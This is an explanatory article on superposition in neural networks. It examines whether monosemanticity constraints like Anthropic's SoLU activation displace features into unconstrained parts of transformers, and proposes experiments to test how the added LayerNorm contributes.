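# Displacement of superposition into the unconstrained parts of networks designed to be monosemantic

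## Superposition, and the parts of a transformer where it can occur

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes from its weights and internal activations. Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time usually works poorly, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore try to prevent this during training, using a constraint that pushes each unit towards one understandable meaning.

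A constraint meant to make a network monosemantic usually covers one component, and the rest of the network trains as before. Features that no longer fit in the constrained component can be displaced, meaning that they reappear elsewhere, mixed together, in activations that nobody inspects. It is hard to tell whether this has happened in a given network, because it looks much like two situations that are more ordinary.

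### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog's snout. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the source of the current theory, considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, but a protein-folding network might represent a chemical structure that nobody has noticed yet. The paper leans towards the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it concedes that this definition is slightly circular.

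In practice, researchers model a feature as a direction in activation space. An activation vector is then a weighted sum, $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. This linear model is an approximation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a fair number of counterexamples and treats the model as useful in some settings, not as a law.

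A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria for monosemanticity in current use, including that a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and that it plays a single causal role. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another, so a claim that a constraint made neurons monosemantic needs to specify the criterion.

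A layer has superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which forces some feature directions to overlap. Some neurons must then be polysemantic, because there are fewer neurons than features. But a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features at right angles, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions still don't overlap, and rotating them back restores one feature per neuron with no loss of information.

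Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. The hypothesis is well supported in small artificial networks, but Barez and colleagues write that it remains a hypothesis in large language models. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity each candidate cause explains.

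### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why training can produce overlapping directions. Three features are represented by three directions of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. To read the features back, we project $h$ onto each direction and apply ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero.

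If only the first feature is present, the three projections are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative values are interference, which occurs because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up the others. Here ReLU sets them to zero, so the recovery is perfect. Errors appear when more than one feature is present at once.

| Features present | Probability | Readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
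| none | $(1-p)^3$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| one | $3p(1-p)^2$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| two | $3p^2(1-p)$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| three | $p^3$ | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The average error is $\tfrac{3}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}p^3$. The alternative without overlap gives two features an axis each and drops the third. Its average error is $p$, because the readout is wrong whenever the dropped feature is present. For features present 1% of the time, the error is about 0.00015 with overlap and 0.01 without, some 66 times as much. For features present half the time, dropping one gives the smaller error. The two errors are equal at $p \approx 0.46$, or at exactly one third if the network outputs the dropped feature's average instead of zero. In the last row of the table, all three features are present. Their directions are equal in length and 120 degrees apart, so they cancel and $h$ is zero. As Shi and colleagues point out,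 no decoder can then distinguish "everything present" from "nothing present".

Networks learn arrangements like this on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. A space with $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

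How well a feature can be recovered depends as much on the readout as on how the features are arranged. Shi and colleagues analyze an opposed pair, two features sharing a single dimension, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. With a ReLU, the readout of each feature becomes nearly perfect as the features get rarer, but the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. Researchers often search for features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, which can score poorly on a feature that is present. A poor probe result on an unconstrained component therefore doesn't establish that the component is free of superposition.

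Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turn the same trade-off into a budget. They define the capacity of a feature as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1. Each of the three features above has capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three add up to 2, the number of dimensions, which is the most that any arrangement can reach. In their toy model the lowest loss gives the most important features a whole dimension and the least important ones nothing. The features in between share, each up to the point where a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for all of them. Sharing occurs only when the features are sparse enough, or more exactly when their values are heavier-tailed than a Gaussian's.

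### A walk through a transformer layer

Most of the cases below involve transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers communicate.

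Each layer has two components. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information between positions. It compares the current position with the others, assigns each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of projections of their streams to the current stream. The feedforward component, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector into a wider layer, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and multiplies the result back down:

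$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2.$$

The coordinates just after $\sigma$ are the MLP neurons. The equations leave out normalisation, which usually happens as each component reads from the stream. LayerNorm centres the vector and rescales it to a fixed spread, so its original size no longer matters. RMSNorm rescales without centring. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

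Of these places, only the MLP neurons have a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture distinguishes from all other directions. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with the neuron axes. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, and get a network with identical behaviour but completely different coordinates. Embeddings and the vectors inside attention heads also lack a privileged basis. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an MLP neuron is monosemantic, but very little sense to ask this about a single coordinate of the residual stream.

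Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, as do the neurons in later layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers must somehow communicate in superposition. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they also expected the pressure towards superposition to be stronger wherever no basis is privileged. Both arguments concern ordinary transformers, so we should expect features to overlap in the residual stream even before anyone constrains the network.

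This account has one known exception, in the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those dimensions took extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. They suspected LayerNorm, which depends slightly on the choice of axes, but the outliers persisted when they replaced it with an RMSNorm with a single scale parameter, which works the same way in any rotated basis. The remaining cause they suspected was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, and the special coordinates did not appear, so they look like a by-product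 of training. The 2023 experiments also showed that transformers train just as well when random rotations remove the special axes.

### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

Where there are no meaningful axes, researchers have to estimate the feature directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a wide, shallow network trained to approximate an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few learned directions. An encoder turns $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a matrix $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. Training minimises $\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps $z$ sparse. $D$ has more columns than $h$ has dimensions, so an SAE can find more directions than there are dimensions, which is why researchers use it on superposition.

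The output is a set of candidate features. The researcher chooses the number of columns, so it doesn't show how many features the network has, and Barez and colleagues note that such methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested SAEs on a small language model they built so that the true output directions would be known. Only eight neurons per MLP layer can fire at once, so the true directions are the neurons' own weights. The best-matching SAE directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

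Ablation tests what a component does by replacing a unit's activation, or a weight, with zero or an average value and measuring what changes. Shi and colleagues report that ablating one neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Ablation can also check a circuit, a small set of units proposed as the explanation of some behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues define faithfulness as the probability of the model's answer when only the circuit's neurons remain, divided by its probability in the full model. Completeness is the same ratio when only the circuit's neurons are removed, so lower is better. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, eleven neurons gave a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the original probability remained without them. The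 test zeroes only MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads running in both conditions, so a circuit can be highly faithful in this sense even when components that the test doesn't ablate do part of the work.

### Displacement and its look-alikes

Suppose a designer penalises MLP neurons that respond to several features. Every feature that helps predict the next token still lowers the training loss, and the penalty applies to only one of the places where the model could represent it. Training may drop the feature, which makes predictions worse. If the layer is wide enough, the feature may get its own neuron. Or the model may represent the feature where the penalty does not apply, in the residual stream, in an attention head, or one step later in the same MLP layer's activations. Elhage and colleagues suspected the last of these in their 2022 SoLU models.

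The capacity budget also gives a reason to expect pressure towards displacement, because if capacity in one component becomes harder to use, training will tend to use more of it where it is still easy to use. Scherlis and colleagues derived their result for a single layer, so applying it across a whole network is an extrapolation, though probably a fair one. The result doesn't show how much superposition actually moves.

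Superposition in an unconstrained part of a network is leftover, rather than displaced, if it is no greater than in a comparable network trained without the constraint. The residual stream is the standard example. Overlapping features in a constrained transformer's residual stream show that the constraint did not remove superposition from the stream, which is worth knowing, especially if the designers implied that it did. They are not evidence that the constraint moved superposition there, because the features may have overlapped just as much without it.

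Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that this is expected in any representation without a privileged basis, even one with as many dimensions as features, because nothing encourages the features to line up with the axes. It can happen in neurons too. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a small trained network whose neurons were polysemantic even though it had fewer features than neurons. The suggested reason is that there are many more ways to encode a computation with overlapping sets of neurons than with separate ones, so training is more likely to find an overlapping encoding. Counting polysemantic units in such a network would greatly overstate the superposition, because the mixing isn't caused by a shortage of dimensions.

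A claim of displacement therefore has to meet three conditions. First, the constrained part must appear to have less superposition than it would without the constraint, since otherwise none has moved out of it. Second, performance must not fall, because a network that predicts worse may have lost the missing features instead of moving them. Third, superposition elsewhere must be greater than in a loss-matched control, which is a network trained without the constraint that predicts equally well. The usual shortcut is to compare with an unconstrained network of the same size. That network will often predict better, and a better predictor may represent more features throughout, which can bias the comparison in either direction.

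Korznikov and colleagues used such controls. They compared a sparse model, which has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, with two unconstrained models. One has the same width, and the other has an eighth as many neurons and reaches the same loss as the sparse model. To score a neuron, a language model wrote a description of it from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Guessing gives 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, the model of equal width 0.667 and the loss-matched model 0.605. Sparsity therefore made the neurons more interpretable, the extra width explains little of the gain, and the sparse model still predicts text as well as the narrower control. These scores cover only MLP neurons, so they bear on the first two conditions but leave the third untested. Testing it would require comparing superposition in the residual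 streams of the sparse model and its loss-matched control, which both have 256 dimensions. Both models are public.

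## How LayerNorm brought back the features that SoLU suppressed

One of the first suspected cases of displacement involved the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function designed to make features line up with MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published it in June 2022. SoLU made the neurons easier to interpret but the models worse at predicting text. Adding an extra LayerNorm restored the models' performance, and the team came to suspect that it did so partly by letting superposition back in.

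### How SoLU suppresses small activations

Many transformers at the time used GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input, so GELU treats every neuron separately. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with softmax, which makes the neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x * \mathrm{softmax}(x), \qquad \mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{\exp(x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j)}.$$

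Here $x$ is the vector of inputs to the layer's neurons, and $*$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The softmax weights add up to one, so a neuron can have a large weight only if the others have small ones. In a layer of four neurons, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), because the two large entries split nearly all the weight. A single large entry is almost unchanged, whereas (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature with its own neuron is therefore mostly preserved, while a feature spread over many neurons comes out small.

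SoLU's exponential exaggerates differences between neurons within a vector, so inputs of 4 and 1 come out in a ratio of about 80 to 1. SoLU also shrinks the whole vector when no entry dominates, because the softmax denominator is then large compared with each exponential. LayerNorm reverses only the shrinking.

Four-neuron examples make SoLU look gentler than it is. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, a lone input of 4 among zeros comes out at about 0.10, because every zero adds $\exp(0) = 1$ to the denominator. The input would have to reach about 7.6 to keep even half of its value. (Negative inputs add less than zeros do, so the threshold in a real network may be lower.)

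### The cost, and the repair

In preliminary experiments, a model with SoLU alone predicted text about as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and larger models suffered more. Elhage and colleagues then inserted a LayerNorm between the activation function and the matrix $W_2$ that maps the neurons back to the residual stream. The feedforward component now added

$$W_2\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(W_1 h' + b_1)) + b_2$$

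to the stream, and the penalty disappeared.

To check this, they trained pairs of models with and without SoLU, ranging from one layer to 64 and from about 10 million parameters to about 50 billion. For each pair, they calculated how large an ordinary model would have to be to match the SoLU model's loss. The result was always between 0.95 and 1.05 times the SoLU model's actual size, and it was 1.01 times for the largest. In most pairs, the losses differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and the ordinary ones at TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but neither kind was consistently better.

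All the SoLU models in these comparisons include the extra LayerNorm. Only the version without it penalises spread-out features, and that version performed like a model 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues describe this result in a couple of sentences, without training curves.

### Why the softmax denominator cancels

With $\mu$ for the mean of a vector's entries and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, LayerNorm is

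$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \frac{v - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

A learned gain and offset for each coordinate usually follow, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Leave all three out for now. If we multiply $v$ by a positive number $\alpha$, then $v - \mu$ and $\sigma$ both grow by the factor $\alpha$, which cancels. The softmax denominator is a single positive number that divides the whole vector, so it cancels too:

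$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{x * \exp(x)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j)}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x * \exp(x)).$$

The following table works this out for four inputs to a layer of four neurons.

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | 0.52 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |
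| (5, 1, 0, 0) | (4.85, 0.02, 0, 0) | 4.85 | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The concentrated vector in the first row starts out 2.8 times as long as the spread-out one in the second (4 against 1.41), and SoLU widens the ratio to 7.3. The matrix $W_2$ can't close this gap, because it is the same for every token and would enlarge both vectors equally. LayerNorm closes it by rescaling each token's vector separately, which gives both a length of 2. In the last row, a degenerate case, the entries are all equal, so centring sends the vector to zero and no rescaling can bring it back.

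Besides undoing the shrinking, LayerNorm amplifies weak features. An input of (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) also becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), so a weak feature comes out as strong as a clear one. With GELU and no LayerNorm, it would stay weak.

Because LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator, $\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x))$ and $\mathrm{LN}(x * \exp(x))$ are the same function and have the same gradients, so the denominator doesn't affect how the weights are trained. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train a model with the exponential activation and switch it to SoLU afterwards. The denominator changes only the values a researcher sees between the activation function and the LayerNorm. Any pressure to align features with neurons must therefore come from the exponential, which exaggerates differences within a vector, together with the normalisation itself.

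In a wide layer, $\epsilon$ may prevent exact cancellation. Suppose that half of 2,048 neurons receive an input of 1 and the other half 0. The standard deviation after SoLU is then about 0.00036, and with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common setting, LayerNorm restores the output to only about 11% of its full length. Very diffuse patterns could therefore stay weak even after LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues ignore $\epsilon$ in their derivation. Their larger models also applied the softmax and the LayerNorm to separate blocks of neurons to reduce communication between processors, and smaller blocks reduce this problem. In informal experiments, the blocks had little effect on performance or interpretability.

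### Two tiers of features

Elhage and colleagues therefore hypothesized that SoLU models store features in two ways. Some features align with neurons, produce large activations and dominate whenever they are present. Others are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm scales them up only then.

The third row of the table shows how the tiers compete when both features are present at once, with an input that is the sum of the first two. The output is almost the same as for the concentrated feature alone, with no coordinate differing by more than 0.006, even though the spread-out feature has a strong effect when it occurs by itself. GELU would give about 0.84 on the second neuron whether or not the first was active, so a later layer could still read the spread-out feature from that neuron.

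If this is right, the model can use features in the spread-out tier only at tokens where nothing in the aligned tier fires strongly. That suits features that are rare or that matter mainly when others are absent. It's less clear how the model would handle a feature that it needs alongside strong ones. It could give that feature its own neuron or compute it in a different layer. With blocks, it could also put the feature in a different block from the strong ones, so that they don't compete.

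Elhage and colleagues inspected the activations before the extra LayerNorm, where the aligned features are large and the spread-out ones are small. A researcher who reads the texts that most strongly activate a neuron will therefore see mainly the aligned features. The team acknowledged that this could lead researchers to believe wrongly that they understand every feature. For some neurons, they also compared activations before and after the LayerNorm, and the results fit the hypothesis. Blinded human ratings favoured SoLU neurons in general.

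A commenter on a LessWrong summary, *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, took the worry further, suggesting that interpretability methods might favour networks that look simple while the real computation is hidden, and that researchers might in turn select methods too weak to detect it. The first concern doesn't fit SoLU very well, since the training loss doesn't reward tidy activations. The second fits better, because researchers chose SoLU with LayerNorm for its cleaner-looking visible neurons and sustained performance, and a model that stored its remaining features out of view would pass both checks.

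### Does recovered performance point to superposition?

Elhage and colleagues also treated the recovery as evidence about ordinary networks. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when the LayerNorm made it possible again, as one would expect if the model needs superposition to predict well. They called this the first real evidence, "albeit circumstantial", for the superposition hypothesis over its rivals. Later accounts have been less careful. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024), for example, presents as a finding that SoLU pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm.

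However, nobody measured superposition at either step. The loss rose at the first step and fell at the second, but a LayerNorm could lower the loss without changing how features overlap. The team first added it hoping to fix the scale of the activations and improve optimisation, and only later considered that it might be bringing back suppressed features.

SoLU probably has a scale problem. Early in training, the inputs to the neurons are typically small and similar, so each softmax weight is close to one divided by the number of neurons. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, SoLU then outputs roughly $x/2048$, where GELU outputs roughly $x/2$. The feedforward layer initially contributes almost nothing, and the gradients that reach $W_1$ through it are also small. Adam's rescaling would offset some of this but perhaps not all. The problem gets worse in wider layers, so this account also predicts that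 the effect should be greater in larger models, as it was.

There is direct evidence that a LayerNorm in this position helps models without SoLU. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) added several operations to transformers with GELU, including a LayerNorm between the activation function and the second feedforward matrix, $W_2$. The aim was to correct a mismatch in which early layers receive much larger gradients than late ones. The added LayerNorm learned smaller gains in early layers, which shrinks the inputs to $W_2$ there and hence its gradients. In a model with 125 million parameters, the full set of changes lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 16.37 to 15.88. Removing only this LayerNorm raised it to 16.14.

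A general benefit of this size could explain about a tenth to a quarter of SoLU's recovery. The step from 16.14 to 15.88 is a gain of about 0.016 nats. Elhage and colleagues equate a 5% change in model size with about 0.01 nats, so a model that performs as if it were 30–50% smaller has lost about 0.07 to 0.14 nats. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different data and models. It is more likely too low than too high, since SoLU has a scale problem that GELU doesn't have, which gives a LayerNorm more to fix.

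The same result slightly weakens the claim that SoLU does not hurt performance. The ordinary models in the comparison had no extra LayerNorm. If adding one had lowered their loss by 0.016 nats, SoLU would have trailed them by the equivalent of about 8% of model size. Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer ordinary model with the extra LayerNorm, but they used it to rate neurons and did not report its loss.

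A third possibility is that the additional LayerNorm helps through its own nonlinearity, rather than through superposition or optimisation. Dividing by the standard deviation is a nonlinear operation, so it lets the network compute functions that it otherwise couldn't. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* proves that a network with only three neurons per layer, built only from linear maps and $L$ LayerNorms, has a VC dimension of at least $L + 2$. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.) The nonlinearity is stronger when LayerNorm works on groups of neurons separately, much as it did in Anthropic's blocked models. If this were the main source of the recovery, we might expect blocks to improve performance, but informally they made little difference, which is weak evidence against the idea.

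It's also uncertain how much superposition SoLU removes on its own. In a student project, *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, small networks with SoLU and no LayerNorm showed superposition at every level of sparsity, and packed nearly 20 features into each dimension when features were rare. But the students applied SoLU to the network's output, while the features were compressed in a hidden layer with no activation function. The result is therefore weak evidence about transformers, where SoLU acts on the hidden neurons.

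### Separating the explanations

Neel Nanda, one of the SoLU team, proposed some direct checks in a list of open problems, *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*. One was to measure how much LayerNorm's scale factor varies between tokens. Another was to look for tokens where the MLP layer as a whole strongly affects the prediction but no single neuron does, as should happen when a feature is smeared over many neurons.

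Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, looked for smearing in a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon. The LayerNorm's scale factor grew roughly logarithmically with the number of tokens in ordinary sentences and in repetitions of the word "ice", but for strings of random words it began to fall steadily after about 25 tokens. When they took the smallest 10% of activations at each position and ablated the corresponding values after the LayerNorm, they found no cluster of small activations with large effects. The LayerNorm also did not enlarge activations more at positions where ablation mattered but no neuron stood out. They concluded that they had no compelling evidence for smearing and that the question remained open, and they warned that the code might contain errors.

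Searching for small activations with large effects was probably the wrong test. At any one position, LayerNorm divides every neuron's activation by the same number, so a neuron that is weak compared with its neighbours stays weak. The hypothesis concerns positions where the whole vector is short. Even there, if a feature were spread over hundreds of neurons, each would have only a small effect, so ablating them individually would show little. Measuring how much LayerNorm enlarged each position was a better test, and its negative result deserves a bit more weight.

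A cleaner experiment would keep LayerNorm's help with training but remove its ability to scale up short vectors. LayerNorm computes its mean and standard deviation separately for each token, as *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) explains. The experiment would instead divide all of a layer's activations by a single number, such as the average standard deviation over a large batch of tokens. This would correct the overall scale, including the tiny activations early in training, but leave the sevenfold gap in the table, because every token is divided by the same number. If SoLU with this fixed scaling matches an ordinary model, the smuggling explanation is unnecessary. If most of the 30–50% penalty remains, the model needs something that only token-by-token rescaling provides. The experiment should also train ordinary models in the same way with no extra LayerNorm, with fixed scaling,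 and with the full LayerNorm, to show how much of any difference is specific to SoLU.

Token-by-token rescaling might still help training in another way, such as by keeping gradients steady from one token to the next. Intervening after training can rule this out. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* made a similar intervention, using fine-tuning to remove every LayerNorm from each of the GPT-2 models with little damage. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, loss rose by only 0.03 nats. So trained transformers usually don't depend much on LayerNorm, even if it helped during training.

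The equivalent test for SoLU would be to switch only the extra LayerNorm in a trained model to fixed scaling, then fine-tune briefly. If the LayerNorm only helped optimisation, the loss should return close to its original value. If the model relies on features in short vectors, the increase in loss should approach the 0.07 to 0.14 nats that SoLU added on its own, and it should be concentrated at tokens where the activations before LayerNorm were small. The fine-tuning would have to be brief because the model could otherwise move those features elsewhere.

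A large rise would show that the model uses what it stores in short vectors, but not that SoLU displaced superposition into them. Testing for displacement would require estimating the feature directions after the LayerNorm and comparing them with those of a control model matched for loss. Nanda has trained pairs of SoLU and GELU models that would be a suitable starting point. The models have one to four layers, and those in each pair share their initial weights and the order of their training data.

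## What the SoLU neuron studies measured

The claim that SoLU makes neurons easier to interpret rests mainly on a rating study in the 2022 paper that introduced it. Elhage and colleagues rated 660 neurons from SoLU and ordinary models. They also checked whether the extra LayerNorm was bringing hidden features back, but examined only one neuron in detail.

### Rating 660 neurons

Establishing what a neuron does can take a long time. Earlier researchers took two papers to confirm that a handful of neurons in an image model detect curves. To compare hundreds of neurons, Elhage and colleagues checked only whether each one had a plausible interpretation at first glance. A rater typically saw 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red showed how strongly it fired on each token. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron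 as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music.

The raters were some of the paper's authors. They saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from. At each of five model sizes, the team drew 60 neurons at random from an ordinary model and 60 from its SoLU counterpart. Another 60 came from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU.

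| Model size | Ordinary | Extra LayerNorm only | SoLU with extra LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about halfway between the other two (16 layers only) | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | not tested | 42% |

Each SoLU model predicts text about as well as its ordinary counterpart, so a difference in overall quality can't explain the gap. Chance probably can't explain it either, at least in the smaller models. With 60 neurons per model, a difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 9 points, and pooling the four smaller sizes reduces that to about 4. But at 64 layers, 33% and 42% correspond to 20 and 25 neurons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

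Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank in the largest model. They suggested that its neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. The ordinary 64-layer model is slight evidence against this, because its neurons passed about as often as those in smaller ordinary models. They also suggested that something about very deep models or their optimisation might weaken SoLU's effect.

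Two raters judged about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, while a third judged about 20% and 60% interpretable. The third rater applied a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore small activations. The team thought this might mean that SoLU's benefit is larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, but hesitated to infer much from it.

The raters saw activations after SoLU had shrunk the weak ones but before the extra LayerNorm, which can make them large again. A rater who counts weak activations against a neuron will therefore find less to object to in a SoLU model, so the third rater's bigger gap may partly reflect the shrinking itself.

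Raters saw the activations that go directly into the next weight matrix in ordinary models, but in SoLU models they saw activations that the LayerNorm changes first. Rating SoLU neurons after the LayerNorm would have been a fairer comparison, but the team did not report blinded ratings made that way.

### The model with only the extra LayerNorm

The control, a model with the added LayerNorm but without SoLU, scored roughly 47%, about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models. Elhage and colleagues took this to suggest that the LayerNorm alone provides some of the interpretability benefit. If it only restored features that SoLU had suppressed, adding it to a model without SoLU should not make the neurons easier to interpret.

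The control's score comes from about 28 neurons out of 60, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 60%. That range covers the whole gap between the ordinary and SoLU scores, so the control could account for anything from none to all of the gap.

If the effect is real, the LayerNorm may improve how a model represents features. It gives nearly every token's activation vector the same length, so features that are active together have to share that length. This might favour using a few strong features at a time. But LayerNorm treats almost all directions alike, so it does little to align features with individual neurons, and the pressure to align them would have to come from the activation function.

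The control's higher score could also come from features hidden in weak activations. A LayerNorm enlarges short vectors whether or not SoLU made them short, so a model without SoLU can also keep features in weak activations, and the LayerNorm can restore them. The model's strong activations would then look cleaner, and raters who saw only those would pass more neurons. The control therefore counts against the view that the LayerNorm only undoes SoLU's suppression, but it doesn't rule out that the LayerNorm helps hide features. Examining the control's weak activations would help determine whether it does.

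Ratings for SoLU without the LayerNorm would also help. In preliminary experiments, Elhage and colleagues had the impression that SoLU alone made neurons much more interpretable, but they reported no scores for that version. Without those scores, we can't tell what effect adding the LayerNorm to a SoLU model has on the share of readable neurons.

### The left/right neuron

The direct evidence for hidden features comes from weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues collected text examples for a variety of neurons at many levels of activation, before and after the LayerNorm. Their strong impression was that neurons that had seemed interpretable fired on many more unrelated examples after the LayerNorm, especially at weak activations.

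One author then tested this on a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they specify parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm.

The LayerNorm can change which tokens a neuron responds to most, even though it divides all the activations at a token by the same number and so can't change which neuron is strongest there. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the first is the left/right neuron. At one token, the activations after SoLU are (0.5, 4, 0, 0), because the word "left" occurs alongside something that another neuron detects strongly. At an unrelated token, they are (0.05, 0.05, 0, 0). Before the LayerNorm, the first neuron is ten times as active on the relevant token. After it, the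 neuron's value is about −0.37 on the relevant token and 1 on the unrelated one. A list of the neuron's examples sorted by activation can therefore look clean before the LayerNorm and mixed after it.

The experiment examined only one neuron, and the author who sorted the examples was not blinded. The team described the experiment as informal and possibly biased, but believed the difference was real because it seemed so striking. They called it "exactly the signature we'd expect" if the LayerNorm were restoring features that SoLU had suppressed.

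The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but unrelated weak activations are not necessarily features. They could be noise that the LayerNorm enlarges along with everything else. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and found many unrelated weak activations even in a feature they considered quite specific, which responds to Arabic script. When this feature was active above 5 on its own scale, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with only 25% when it was barely active.

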